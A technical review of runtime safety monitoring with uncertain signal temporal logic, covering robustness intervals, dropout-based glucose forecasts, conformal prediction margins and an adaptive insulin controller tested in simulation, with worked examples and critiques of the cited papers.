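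The definition printed by Ma and colleagues gives a much narrower interval because it divides the standard deviation by √N, where N is the number of randomized forecasts. That formula describes the uncertainty in the forecasts' mean, not the range where a single glucose value is likely to fall. With N = 30, the number Dong and colleagues use, the interval shrinks from 70.4–109.6 to 86.4–93.6, which contains only 28 percent of the bell curve. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues treat the confidence level as the share of the curve inside the interval, which requires the undivided standard deviation. Dong and colleagues refer to the curve's confidence interval without giving a formula. The examples below take the intervals as given.

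### Strong and weak satisfaction

Ma and colleagues introduced Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty (STL-U), which keeps the operators of STL and adds a confidence level to each atomic condition. For example, G[0,180] (BG₉₀% > 70) requires the 90 percent interval for glucose to stay above 70 for the next three hours.

A flowpipe strongly satisfies an atomic condition if every value in the interval meets it, and weakly satisfies it if at least one value does. For the condition "glucose above 70", the interval [82, 104] gives strong satisfaction, [60, 80] gives only weak satisfaction, and [40, 65] gives neither. "Always" requires the chosen kind of satisfaction at every step in its window, and "eventually" requires it at at least one step. Negation switches between the two kinds, so a flowpipe strongly satisfies "not φ" exactly when it does not weakly satisfy φ. Ma and colleagues recommend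 strong satisfaction for strict requirements such as safety, and weak satisfaction for softer ones such as limits on energy use.

The method can also work backward from a requirement to the confidence levels at which it holds. If the bell curve has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, the limit of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean. The flowpipe then strongly satisfies "above 70" at any confidence level up to about 95.4 percent. For an "always" formula, the maximum confidence level is the lowest maximum found at any step.

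Ma and colleagues designed STL-U for systems in which software interacts with physical processes. Their first example is automated insulin delivery, but their tests all used city data. One test was a traffic simulation based on New York data, with ten services and 390 requirements covering noise, traffic, air pollution and similar matters. If a navigation service asked to send cars past a school, for example, the monitor would check the predicted noise and pollution there before a control center approved the request. Over 30 simulated days, the air quality index (lower is cleaner) was 43 with the STL-U monitor, 57 with an ordinary STL monitor that checked single forecasts, and 68 with no monitor. The two monitored systems also used different predictors, so some or all of the difference between them may be due to better forecasts rather than the logic. In one run, the STL-U monitor checked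 130,000 flowpipes in about 281 seconds, or roughly two milliseconds each.

### The robustness interval

Strong and weak satisfaction do not measure how serious a violation could be. The intervals [69, 140] and [45, 72] both weakly satisfy "above 70", but the second includes dangerously low glucose. Dong and colleagues therefore calculate a robustness interval, which extends the robustness degree of ordinary STL to a flowpipe. Its lower bound is the worst case and its upper bound is the best case.

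| Formula | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic condition | Smallest margin in the predicted interval | Largest margin in the predicted interval |
| not φ | Minus the upper bound of φ | Minus the lower bound of φ |
| φ and ψ | Smaller of the two lower bounds | Smaller of the two upper bounds |
| always φ | Smallest lower bound in the window | Smallest upper bound in the window |
| eventually φ | Largest lower bound in the window | Largest upper bound in the window |
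| φ until ψ | Best score, calculated from lower bounds | Best score, calculated from upper bounds |

In an example from Dong and colleagues, the requirement is that glucose always stays above 70 mg/dL. At one step, the flowpipe predicts glucose between 60 and 80, and subtracting 70 gives a robustness interval of [−10, +10]. At a later step, the prediction is between 40 and 65, which gives [−30, −5]. "Always" takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, so the result is [−30, −5]. Even the most favorable trace in the flowpipe falls 5 mg/dL below the limit. If the requirement were that glucose is *eventually* above 70, the same two steps would give [−10, +10], because "eventually" takes the larger bounds.

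For "until", the monitor scores each step as in ordinary STL, but separately for the lower and upper bounds. For example, the formula might be "glucose stays above 70 until it is above 80", and the flowpipe [72, 78], [74, 84] and [82, 92]. The worst margin above 70 so far is [2, 8] at every step, because glucose is lowest at the first step. The margins above 80 are [−8, −2], [−6, 4] and [2, 12], so the scores are [−8, −2], [−6, 4] and [2, 8]. The largest lower and upper bounds are 2 and 8. Both are positive, so every trace in the flowpipe satisfies the formula.

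The algorithm evaluates a formula recursively, starting with the atomic conditions and combining their intervals. Dong and colleagues state that its running time grows linearly with the length of the flowpipe. This is true for a single "always" or "eventually", which needs one pass. The printed procedure for "until" has one loop inside another, so its running time grows with the square of the length, although keeping a running minimum would avoid most of the repetition. Nested time operators also repeat work unless the program stores earlier results. These inefficiencies matter little in their experiments, where the flowpipes have only 10 steps for insulin and 20 for driving, and the requirements use only "always".

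The printed algorithm has a more serious problem when a window starts in the future. For "always" and "eventually", it starts from the present value even if the window excludes it. If glucose is 90 now and must be above 80 at some point between 10 and 30 minutes from now, the algorithm would count the present reading as meeting the requirement, even if every forecast in the window were below 80. The definition in the table does not have this fault, and the experiments avoid it because their windows start immediately.

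### What the bounds tell a controller

If the lower bound is positive, every trace in the flowpipe satisfies the requirement, so the forecast gives no reason to change the action. If the upper bound is negative, every trace violates it. If the interval spans zero, the outcome is undecided, and the designer has to choose how cautious the controller should be.

Dong and colleagues base their dosing and driving rules on the lower bound, so a controller can respond when only part of the flowpipe violates the requirement. This is cautious for low glucose, but it discards information. The predictions [40, 65] and [40, 200] both have a lower bound of −30 against the requirement "above 70", even though the first range is entirely below 70 and the second is too wide to tell whether glucose will be low. The upper bounds, −5 and +130, would distinguish them.

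Neither bound gives the time of the violation. A predicted low of 40 produces the same −30 whether it is three minutes away or thirty. A controller that needs a deadline for its correction, as KnowSafe does, has to check the interval for each time step.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Dong and colleagues prove that the lower bound of the robustness interval is positive exactly when the flowpipe strongly satisfies the formula, and that the upper bound is positive exactly when the flowpipe weakly satisfies it. These equivalences can fail when a margin is exactly zero, which rarely matters in practice.

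The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For an atomic condition, a positive smallest margin means that every value in the interval meets the condition. The proof then shows, for each operator, that if the claim holds for the parts of a formula, it holds for the whole.

The written definition of "until" in Ma and colleagues does not require φ to hold at the moment when ψ becomes true, but their algorithm and the rule of Dong and colleagues both do. Suppose the formula is "glucose stays below 80 until it is at least 80", and glucose rises from 78 to 85. This satisfies the formula under the written definition, but the rule gives a negative robustness degree because no reading can be both below 80 and at least 80. The theorem therefore needs the stricter version of "until".

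The theorem applies only to the flowpipe, not to the patient or the car. Suppose the predicted glucose interval is [95, 120], but the patient goes for an unplanned run and their glucose falls to 62. The theorem remains true because the lower bound was +25 and the flowpipe strongly satisfied "above 70".

Even if the 95 percent interval at each step is accurate, the chance that the whole trace stays inside the flowpipe over ten steps could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, depending on how much the errors at different steps overlap. The check also covers only the forecast period. Dong and colleagues write their requirements with an unlimited time window, but the insulin forecast covers only 30 minutes, and a dose can keep lowering glucose for hours.

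### When no single future satisfies the formula

Both papers explain weak satisfaction as meaning that some trace in the flowpipe satisfies the formula. This explanation is wrong for some formulas. Take the impossible requirement "glucose is below 70 and above 180" and a predicted interval of [60, 200]:

- The margin for "below 70" is 70 − BG, which ranges from −130 to +10.
- The margin for "above 180" is BG − 180, which ranges from −120 to +20.
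- "And" takes the smaller bound in each case, giving [−130, +10].

The upper bound is positive, so the theorem implies that the flowpipe weakly satisfies the requirement. But no glucose value can meet both conditions. The closest value is 125, which misses each limit by 55, so the true best case is −55.

The explanation in words fails, but the theorem still holds because the recursive definition in Ma and colleagues gives the same result. Under that definition, a flowpipe weakly satisfies "φ and ψ" if it weakly satisfies φ and ψ separately, so a different value can meet each condition. Here 60 meets the first and 200 meets the second. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues reduce a similar case, "x is above zero and x is below zero", to two separate checks in the same way.

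A negative upper bound still proves that every trace in the flowpipe violates the formula. However, the bound can also be positive when every trace violates it, in which case a monitor could classify a certain violation as only possible.

This requirement is unrealistic for a patient, but the same calculation affects the ordinary one, "above 70 and below 180". For the interval [60, 200], the rules give [−20, +120]. The upper bound is correctly positive, since glucose could stay in range, but it is too large. The target range is only 110 mg/dL wide, so no reading inside it can be more than 55 mg/dL from the nearest limit. The lower bound of −20 is exact, because the smallest margin over the interval is the same whether the monitor checks the conditions together or separately. Dosing rules that use only the lower bound are therefore unaffected. The upper bound matters when Dong and colleagues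 calibrate the predictor, because their scoring formula uses it whenever the recorded glucose violates the requirement.

"Or" can cause the opposite error. Every glucose value is either above 70 or below 180, but for a predicted range of [60, 200], the lower bounds for the two conditions are −10 and −20. "Or" takes the larger, which is still negative, so the flowpipe does not strongly satisfy the requirement even though every trace in it does. The resulting alarm would be false, whereas the error with "and" can make a violation look less certain than it is.

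### Other interval versions of STL

Earlier online monitors used intervals for a different kind of uncertainty. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) calculates an interval that covers the robustness of every possible continuation of a signal observed up to the present. If the lowest reading so far is 74, the robustness of "always above 70" can be at most 4. Once the upper bound reaches zero, no continuation can raise the robustness above zero, as *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) illustrates with a speed signal. These bounds are safe but often wide, because they include futures that are unlikely according to a forecast.

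*Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (Visconti, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) instead puts intervals around the measurements, to allow for noisy or missing readings from air-pollution sensors. Its definition allows an interval at every moment, although Dong and colleagues describe the work as covering missing values at specific times. It uses the same minimum and maximum rules to combine intervals.

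Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, also use these rules, and allow the thresholds themselves to be uncertain. If the limit for low glucose were between 65 and 75, a prediction of [60, 80] would give [−15, +15]. They prove that the robustness of every trace inside the predicted intervals lies within the calculated interval. They call a result that spans zero "undefined", which avoids wrongly claiming that some trace satisfies the formula. They also state that the calculated interval is generally wider than necessary, but in one simulated control task it was exact at 107 of 119 time steps and took about a tenth as long to compute as the exact answer.

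The rules for combining intervals were already known, so the main novelty in Dong and colleagues' work is where the intervals come from and how the controller uses them. Their intervals lack a guarantee about how often the real trace will stay inside. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee by testing predicted sets of states on fresh samples. It distinguishes the probability that a trajectory is inside the set at one time from the probability that it stays inside throughout, and uses the second for formulas that span time.

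In a simulated drone flight, their method gave a robustness interval of [0.035, 0.131], which should contain the robustness values of at least 90.9 percent of new flights. Estimating robustness directly from complete flights gave a narrower interval, [0.063, 0.120], with a higher guarantee of 97.8 percent. However, the direct estimate took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4, and changing the formula would require new samples. Both guarantees assume that the starting conditions and disturbances of new flights come from the same distribution as those in the samples. A patient who starts skipping lunch, or a driver who starts braking later, would break that assumption.

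## Producing the predicted range and testing whether it can be trusted

The robustness interval depends on the quality of the predicted range. If the glucose range is too narrow, the monitor misses dangerous lows, and if it is too wide, the monitor raises too many alarms. Dong and colleagues obtain their range from a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. Such a network normally gives the same forecast for the same input, so they produce a range by repeating the forecast with parts of the network randomly disabled each time.

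### Thirty forecasts from one network

They trained one network each for adults, adolescents and children, using 70 simulated days from each of ten virtual patients per group. The inputs include sensor readings, carbohydrates, insulin doses and the time of day. The trained network then produces a range in four steps:

1. Software draws a random mask, a grid with one number for each connection between neurons. It multiplies each connection's weight by its number, so a 0 removes the connection and a 1 leaves it unchanged.
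2. The masked network forecasts glucose for the next ten steps, or 30 minutes.
3. The software repeats this with new masks until it has 30 forecasts.
4. For each time step, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 30 values and fits a bell curve. The middle 95 percent of the curve extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the mean.

Dong and colleagues use the dropout rate p for the share of connections kept, rather than the usual share removed, so a mask with p = 0.9 removes about one connection in ten. Ma and colleagues describe the four kinds of mask that both papers compare. Bernoulli dropout removes all the outgoing connections of a randomly chosen neuron, while Bernoulli DropConnect removes connections individually. The two Gaussian versions multiply the weights by random numbers with a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − p)/p, so the standard deviation is 0.5 when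 p is 0.8. Engineers call the result a Bayesian network because the masked copies approximate a probability distribution over possible networks.

The spread of the forecasts shows how much the output changes when the network loses some connections, but it does not directly measure how much a patient's glucose varies. For the patient who might eat dinner on time or late, removing a tenth of the connections might scatter the forecasts between 88 and 102, with none near the 60 that follows a late dinner. Lowering p would remove more connections and scatter the forecasts more widely, but the masking procedure does not determine how wide the range should be.

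### Choosing the width

One test of the range is whether it contains the value that the patient's glucose actually reaches, but a wide enough range always passes. A forecast of 20 to 600 mg/dL would contain almost any reading, but its lower end is 50 mg/dL below the required minimum of 70, so it would set off an alarm at every step.

Ma and colleagues showed this problem in their city data. They chose the mask and dropout rate in different ways, then checked how often the monitor's verdict on the predicted range matched its verdict on the recorded trace. The F1 score for this agreement was 0.22 when they chose the settings that best contained the recorded air-quality traces, and 0.81 when they used a loss function (a penalty score) that also took the requirement into account. This loss separately checks whether the range and the trace agree on strong satisfaction, whether they agree on weak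 satisfaction, and whether the range contains the trace. Each check is pass or fail, so missing the limit by 1 counts the same as missing it by 40.

Dong and colleagues replace these checks with amounts:

L = −β·η_r + (1 − β)·η_d

The first part, η_r, rewards agreement with the requirement. It is the lower bound of the robustness interval if the recorded trace satisfies the requirement, and the negative of the upper bound if the trace violates it. The second part, η_d, adds up how far the recorded value lies outside the range at each step, counting zero if it is inside. A lower loss is better. The weight β was 0.5 in the insulin experiments.

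The following example uses a single step, a recorded glucose of 80 and the requirement "above 70":

| Predicted range | η_r | η_d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 130 | −20 | 0 | +10 |
| 76 to 92 | +6 | 0 | −3 |
| 84 to 90 | +14 | 4 | −5 |
| 120 to 130 | +50 | 40 | −5 |

The loss rightly penalizes the widest range, but it ranks 84 to 90, which misses the recorded value, above 76 to 92, which contains it. It also gives 120 to 130, which is much too high, the same score as 84 to 90. With β at 0.5, each extra mg/dL by which the range is too high improves the score through η_r as much as it worsens it through η_d. A ten-step forecast gives some protection because η_r depends only on the worst step, while η_d adds up the misses at all ten, so a range that is too high throughout would score badly. But if the range is too high only at the lowest point of the trace, where accuracy matters most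 for detecting hypoglycemia, the error may not worsen the score.

Although Dong and colleagues call this a loss function, they do not use it to train the network's weights. They calculate it on five days of validation data for each combination of mask and dropout rate, and keep the combination with the lowest result. This was Bernoulli DropConnect with p = 0.8 for adults and 0.9 for adolescents, and Gaussian dropout with p = 0.9 for children. They then tested the chosen settings on ten more simulated days and compared them with settings chosen by the two older losses:

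| F1 score | Containment only | Pass-or-fail agreement | Proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Children | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The proposed loss has the highest F1 score in every group, but the score treats "glucose stays in range" as the positive result, so a correct alarm adds nothing to it. Dong and colleagues report violations in 48 percent of the adult data, 23 percent of the adolescent data and 52 percent of the child data. If the test days had the same proportions, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.68 for adults, 0.87 for adolescents and 0.65 for children. The proposed method scores far better than this for adults and children, but worse for adolescents. Such a monitor would be useless, so the comparison mainly shows that this F1 score measures hazard detection poorly when most of the data are safe.

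Dong and colleagues also do not report how often their 95 percent ranges contained the true glucose. The 95 percent figure therefore describes the bell curve fitted to the 30 forecasts, and the chance that a patient's glucose falls inside the range could be quite different. The best settings can also depend on the requirement. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, changing "always" to "eventually" in the requirement switched the best mask from Gaussian to Bernoulli dropout.

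### From one step to a whole trace

A range that contains the true glucose 95 percent of the time at each step will contain the whole half-hour trace less often. If the errors at the ten steps were independent, the chance of containing the whole trace would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. For the 20 steps of the driving forecast, also assuming independence, it would be about 36 percent.

Glucose errors are unlikely to be independent, since an unannounced meal raises many later readings together. The misses will tend to occur in the same traces, so the true figure is probably above 60 percent. Only the lower edge of the range matters for hypoglycemia. If half the misses fall below it, ten independent readings would all stay above that edge 78 percent of the time.

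One solution is to divide the permitted 5 percent failure rate among the ten steps, giving each 0.5 percent. The whole trace then stays inside the range at least 95 percent of the time, however the errors are related. If the errors follow a bell curve, this makes the range 43 percent wider. The extra width is mostly unnecessary if the errors rise and fall together. Giving each trace a single score is often more efficient.

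### Setting the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction does this by measuring the errors a predictor makes on data that the designers kept out of its training. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to build a monitor as follows:

1. Train any predictor and set aside K complete traces as a calibration set.
2. Give each calibration trace a score, which is the robustness degree of the forecast minus that of the recorded trace. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
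3. Choose a permitted failure rate δ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The margin C is the score in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. During operation, raise an alarm unless the robustness degree of the new forecast is greater than C.

With 199 calibration traces and δ = 0.05, C is the 190th score. Suppose this is 14 mg/dL. If the lowest glucose in a forecast is 88, it is 18 above the limit of 70. This margin is larger than C, so the monitor raises no alarm. A forecast low of 80 is only 10 above the limit, so the monitor raises an alarm.

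The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new trace is exchangeable with the calibration traces, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of ranking in the first 190, in which case the forecast is too optimistic by at most C. The guarantee doesn't require a normal distribution, and it holds even for a poor network, though a poor network produces a larger C and more alarms.

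The guarantee limits missed violations to at most 5 percent of all traces, not 5 percent of violations. If glucose falls below 70 in only 4 percent of half-hour periods, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues also note that the probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new traces. A monitor might therefore work well for most patients and badly for a few.

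They tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 meters for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration flights and 100 test flights. The forecast error was within C on 96 of the test flights, close to the intended 95 percent, and every flight that the monitor classified as safe stayed above the limit.

A second version of the method calibrates a separate range for each step, dividing δ among the steps, and then finds the worst robustness degree over those ranges. This is very similar to checking a flowpipe, and it can show which step and condition caused an alarm. However, it was more conservative in the F-16 test and needs much more data. For 200 steps and δ = 0.05, a finite C requires at least 3,999 calibration traces, compared with 19 for the single-score method. The later lane-keeping test in the CARLA driving simulator had 200 calibration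 traces and used only the single-score method.

Insulin data would need careful sampling. Dong and colleagues used a sliding window to cut about 413,000 one-hour samples per group from their simulations, so neighboring samples are almost identical. Calibration traces must be exchangeable with the new trace. One sample from each of the ten patients in a group would support a guarantee of at most 91 percent for a new patient, however many hours of data each patient provides.

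### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the patient starts a new job, falls ill or changes their diet. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) allows for some change by assuming a limit on the statistical distance between the calibration data and the new data. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin during operation and assumes no such limit.

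The monitor checks the safety requirement directly because unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous. In a preliminary test, a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart was run with different gravity and a pole of different length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very unlike the training data, but the pole stayed safely upright. A monitor that only looked for unfamiliar data would have raised false alarms.

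The adaptive method changes the failure rate used to calculate the margin after each forecast:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, δₜ is the rate in use at time t, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and the learning rate γ to 0.005. δₜ then falls by 0.0045 after a miss, which tends to widen the margin, and rises by 0.0005 after a success. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so over time the method settles at one miss in ten.

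The adjustment is always late, because the software cannot score a forecast until the forecast period ends. With a 30-minute insulin forecast, a change in the patient's response to insulin would not begin to affect the margin for half an hour.

The guarantee holds for any data, but only as an average over time. After T steps, the share of successful forecasts is at least 1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ). With Lin and colleagues' settings, this minimum is 79.5 percent after 200 steps but only 6 percent after 25. For a day of three-minute insulin steps, T is 480 and the minimum is 85.6 percent. That allows up to 69 misses, or nearly three and a half hours, and they could all come after dinner. The method can also meet its target by making the margin infinite for a while, in which case the monitor raises an alarm whatever the forecast.

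Lin and colleagues combine the method with incremental learning to reduce the number of false alarms. The software saves the situations where the forecast was badly wrong, sorts them into clusters and trains an additional network for each new cluster. During operation, it uses whichever network best matches the recent data. It keeps the original network so that it doesn't lose what it had already learned. In one test, a retrained network forecast corners better but straight sections worse.

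They tested the monitor in two simulations, each with a learned controller steering at constant throttle. In one, a small car had to stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls of a corridor while some of its laser distance readings were missing or noisy. In the other, a race car had to avoid up to five other vehicles, after training with only one. The monitor forecast five steps ahead. The table gives recall, the share of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by precision, the share of alarms that were correct:

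| Monitor | Small car, five readings missing | Small car, noisy readings | Race car, up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with no margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with incremental learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

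The combined method predicted at least 94 percent of violations in all three settings, with an average warning of 4.75 to 4.93 steps out of a possible five. But it also raised more false alarms. With five other vehicles on the track, about four in ten alarms were false.

The results with missing laser readings show that an average guarantee may reveal little about safety. Adaptive conformal prediction kept its errors within the promised limits, but without incremental learning it predicted only 56 percent of violations, no more than the ordinary conformal method. Most of the improvement came from better forecasts. However, incremental learning reduced precision in this setting from 0.92 to 0.76. Lin and colleagues explain that fewer errors were large enough for the software to save, so the new networks did not fully restore forecast accuracy.

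Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its 90 percent target, as its assumptions would suggest. Its margin covered 72 percent of errors with the noisiest laser readings and 64 percent with five other vehicles. The robust version covered only 36 to 52 percent without incremental learning. The measured shift was larger than the robust version allowed for, but allowing for any shift should widen the margin, so this does not explain why it did worse than the ordinary version in every setting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the robust method. Both simulations also gave the monitor exact information about the car's position and the obstacles, and its alarms never changed what the car did.

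### When the controller changes the data

Acting on the alarms can also make the calibration data unrepresentative. Suppose an engineer calibrates an insulin monitor while the controller ignores it, then connects the two. When the monitor predicts low glucose, the controller cuts insulin, and glucose often ends up higher than forecast, which is a fairly harmless error. But if the controller also adds insulin when the monitor predicts high glucose, glucose may end up lower than forecast, perhaps by more than any error in the calibration set. The new traces come from a different process, so they are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, even if the patient has not changed.

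*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes the same problem for a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car's plan depends on how far the pedestrian might stray from the predicted path, but the pedestrian's path depends on how the car drives. So data on people crossing in front of a slow car are a poor guide to what they will do if it accelerates.

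One solution is to change the car's plan in stages. The car starts with a safe distance, such as 2 meters, and follows one plan for many runs. The software then recalibrates, using the largest prediction error in each run as that run's score. Before changing the plan, it adds a margin for how much the pedestrian might react to the change. This maintains the chosen probability of safety at every stage if the first distance is safe and the designers have a valid limit on how strongly people react.

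It also requires a lot of data. For a 5 percent failure rate and 95 percent confidence in the calibration, the formula requires at least 600 runs per stage. If an insulin system could collect one independent trace a day, each stage would take more than a year and a half.

Their follow-up paper, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to controllers that respond continuously to the state of the system, as an insulin controller does. It includes a short example of how a calibrated margin can fail. A control u must keep a quantity x at or above zero. The controller's model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction of the control's effect backward. During calibration u is always negative, x rises, and every run is safe. The errors measured in these runs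 give a margin r.

A safety filter then uses the model and the margin r to choose u. When x reaches zero, the filter requires u to be at least r, which the model predicts will push x up, but x actually falls below zero. The model's error at that point is at least 2r, twice the margin, and a larger margin would only make the filter push harder in the wrong direction. The proposed remedy is again to update the controller in stages, with a limit on how much the model error may grow each time.

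Other methods avoid the stages but have different weaknesses. Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the data, so it can be used with a controller that reacts to it. But the 2026 paper notes that it generally gives no probability that the controlled system will stay safe. Another approach reweights the old data to resemble the new data. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this requires knowing how the two distributions are related, which is hard to estimate when the system has many variables.

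With a person in the loop, the limit on how strongly they react is likely to be the hardest part to justify. For insulin, that limit would have to cover how much patients change their eating and manual doses when the pump changes its doses. A patient who finds that the pump usually prevents lows may stop carrying glucose tablets or checking the sensor before bed, and data collected before the patient trusted the pump would not show how large that change could be.

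## Adapting insulin doses to the monitor's warnings in simulation

A warning of low glucose helps a patient only if it changes the insulin dose in time. To test whether it can, Dong and colleagues modified the basal-bolus controller that comes with the UVA/PADOVA simulator. The original controller makes no forecasts. It delivers basal insulin at a constant rate, proportional to the patient's body weight, and adds a bolus when the patient eats. The bolus depends on the carbohydrates in the meal and on how far glucose is from a target. The usual formula for such a dose is:

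bolus = carbohydrates / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / correction factor

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is the amount by which one unit lowers glucose. For a patient with a ratio of 10 grams per unit, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit and a target glucose of 120 mg/dL, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 160 mg/dL requires a bolus of 7 units, 6 for the food and 1 for the correction.

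The adaptive version, which Dong and colleagues call a proof of concept, changes the basal rate and the timing of the bolus.

### Choosing the basal rate

The monitor checks "always above 70" and "always below 180" separately, and the controller uses the lower bound of each robustness interval. Every three minutes, it works down the following list and applies the first rule that matches:

| Order | Worst-case margin | Meaning | Basal rate |
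|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-glucose margin below −20 | Range extends below 50 mg/dL | 0 |
| 2 | Low-glucose margin from −20 to 0 | Lowest value is 50 to 70 | 80% of default |
| 3 | High-glucose margin from −70 to 0 | Highest value is 180 to 250 | 120% of default |
| 4 | High-glucose margin below −70 | Range extends above 250 | 150% of default |
| 5 | Both margins positive | Whole range is between 70 and 180 | Default |

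Suppose the predicted range runs from 60 to 260 mg/dL. The worst-case margin is 60 − 70 = −10 for low glucose and 180 − 260 = −80 for high glucose, so the forecast violates both limits. The high-glucose margin alone would raise the basal rate to 150 percent. But the low-glucose margin matches the second rule, so the controller cuts the rate to 80 percent without checking the rules for high glucose. If the range ran from 45 to 260, the controller would stop basal insulin completely.

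Giving low glucose priority makes sense for a pump that cannot raise glucose. But if glucose does climb to 260, the controller will have reduced insulin when the patient needed more. It can reverse the decision three minutes later.

The rules also make the dose sensitive to small changes in the forecast. A forecast range of 60 to 260 mg/dL gives 80 percent of the default basal rate, but raising the lower end to 71 mg/dL nearly doubles the dose, to 150 percent of the default. Since the width of the range depends on how the designers calibrated the network, poor calibration can cause a wrong dose.

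Most of these adjustments are small compared with a meal bolus. If the patient above has a default basal rate of 1 unit per hour, cutting it to 80 percent for half an hour withholds 0.1 units, which would eventually leave glucose about 4 mg/dL higher. Stopping the pump for half an hour withholds 0.5 units and would raise glucose by about 20 mg/dL, but this also takes hours. The 80 percent rule covers predicted lows down to 50 mg/dL, although a glucose of 52 already needs a prompt response. For a predicted low of 52, the controller would stop the pump only if a later forecast fell below 50, which might be too late to help.

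### Moving the meal bolus

The controller also receives the time of the next planned meal. It starts checking K steps beforehand, with 45 minutes as the suggested value, and follows these rules:

1. If glucose is at or below 70 mg/dL, or the predicted range reaches 70 or lower, it waits.
2. Otherwise, it delivers the whole meal bolus immediately and records that it has done so, to prevent a second dose.
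3. If it has still not delivered the bolus when the meal begins, it does so then, whatever the forecast.

Because the controller acts at the first opportunity, a patient with no sign of low glucose gets the bolus the full 45 minutes early. With the range of 60 to 260, a single low value at the edge of the forecast can make the controller hold back the bolus as well as cut the basal rate.

Dong and colleagues attribute the 45 minutes to medical guidelines, but that is long for the rapid-acting insulin that pumps use. They also cite a review, *Optimal prandial timing of bolus insulin in diabetes management* (Slattery, Amiel and Choudhary, 2017), for a benefit from taking the bolus 15 to 30 minutes before a meal. The review itself favors 15 to 20 minutes, as does a national guideline, *The 2021–2022 position of Brazilian Diabetes Society on insulin therapy*. Manufacturers recommend 15 minutes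 for rapid-acting types and 30 to 45 minutes for regular human insulin, which acts more slowly, according to *Improvement in insulin injection timing and glucometrics using a connected insulin cap* (Gomez-Peralta, Borrachero and colleagues, 2026).

The safety check before an early bolus has two gaps. A 30-minute forecast made 45 minutes before a meal ends 15 minutes before the patient eats. The forecast also uses only past insulin doses, so it estimates whether glucose will fall too low if the controller doesn't deliver the bolus.

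Suppose the same patient has a glucose of 88 mg/dL before a 60-gram meal, and the predicted range is 76 to 100. The check passes, and the formula gives a bolus of 5.2 units. If a tenth of that insulin has acted by the time the meal arrives, it will have lowered glucose by about 21 mg/dL, so a level that would otherwise have stayed at 88 is already hypoglycemic at 67. The monitor may detect the fall and stop basal insulin, but the amount withheld is very small compared with the bolus.

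If the meal never comes, the imbalance is worse. A pump delivering 1 unit of basal insulin per hour would have to withhold it for seven hours to make up for a 7-unit bolus. The Brazilian guideline allows insulin to be given after the meal for young children when it is uncertain how much they will eat, whereas this controller gives it before the meal.

### How early the warnings came

Dong and colleagues simulated 85 days for each of the 30 virtual patients to train, calibrate and test the predictors. They then ran a separate seven-day simulation in which the controller acted on the warnings.

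The first comparison tested only the monitor. The baseline was an ordinary STL monitor that used the same networks but checked only the mean of the 30 randomized forecasts and ignored their spread. Pre-alert time is the time between a monitor's first warning and the hazard. Dong and colleagues counted two hazards of the same type within 30 minutes as one.

| Group and hazard | Baseline warning (minutes) | Proposed warning (minutes) | Baseline F1 | Proposed F1 |
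|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, low glucose | 0.6 | 23.9 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Adults, high glucose | 1.9 | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| **Adults, overall** | **1.2** | **23.0** | **0.54** | **0.93** |
| Adolescents, low glucose | 4.2 | 24.9 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Adolescents, high glucose | 10.6 | 22.6 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| **Adolescents, overall** | **9.2** | **23.1** | **0.78** | **0.71** |
| Children, low glucose | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
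| Children, high glucose | 21.2 | 27.7 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| **Children, overall** | **10.6** | **18.7** | **0.88** | **0.90** |

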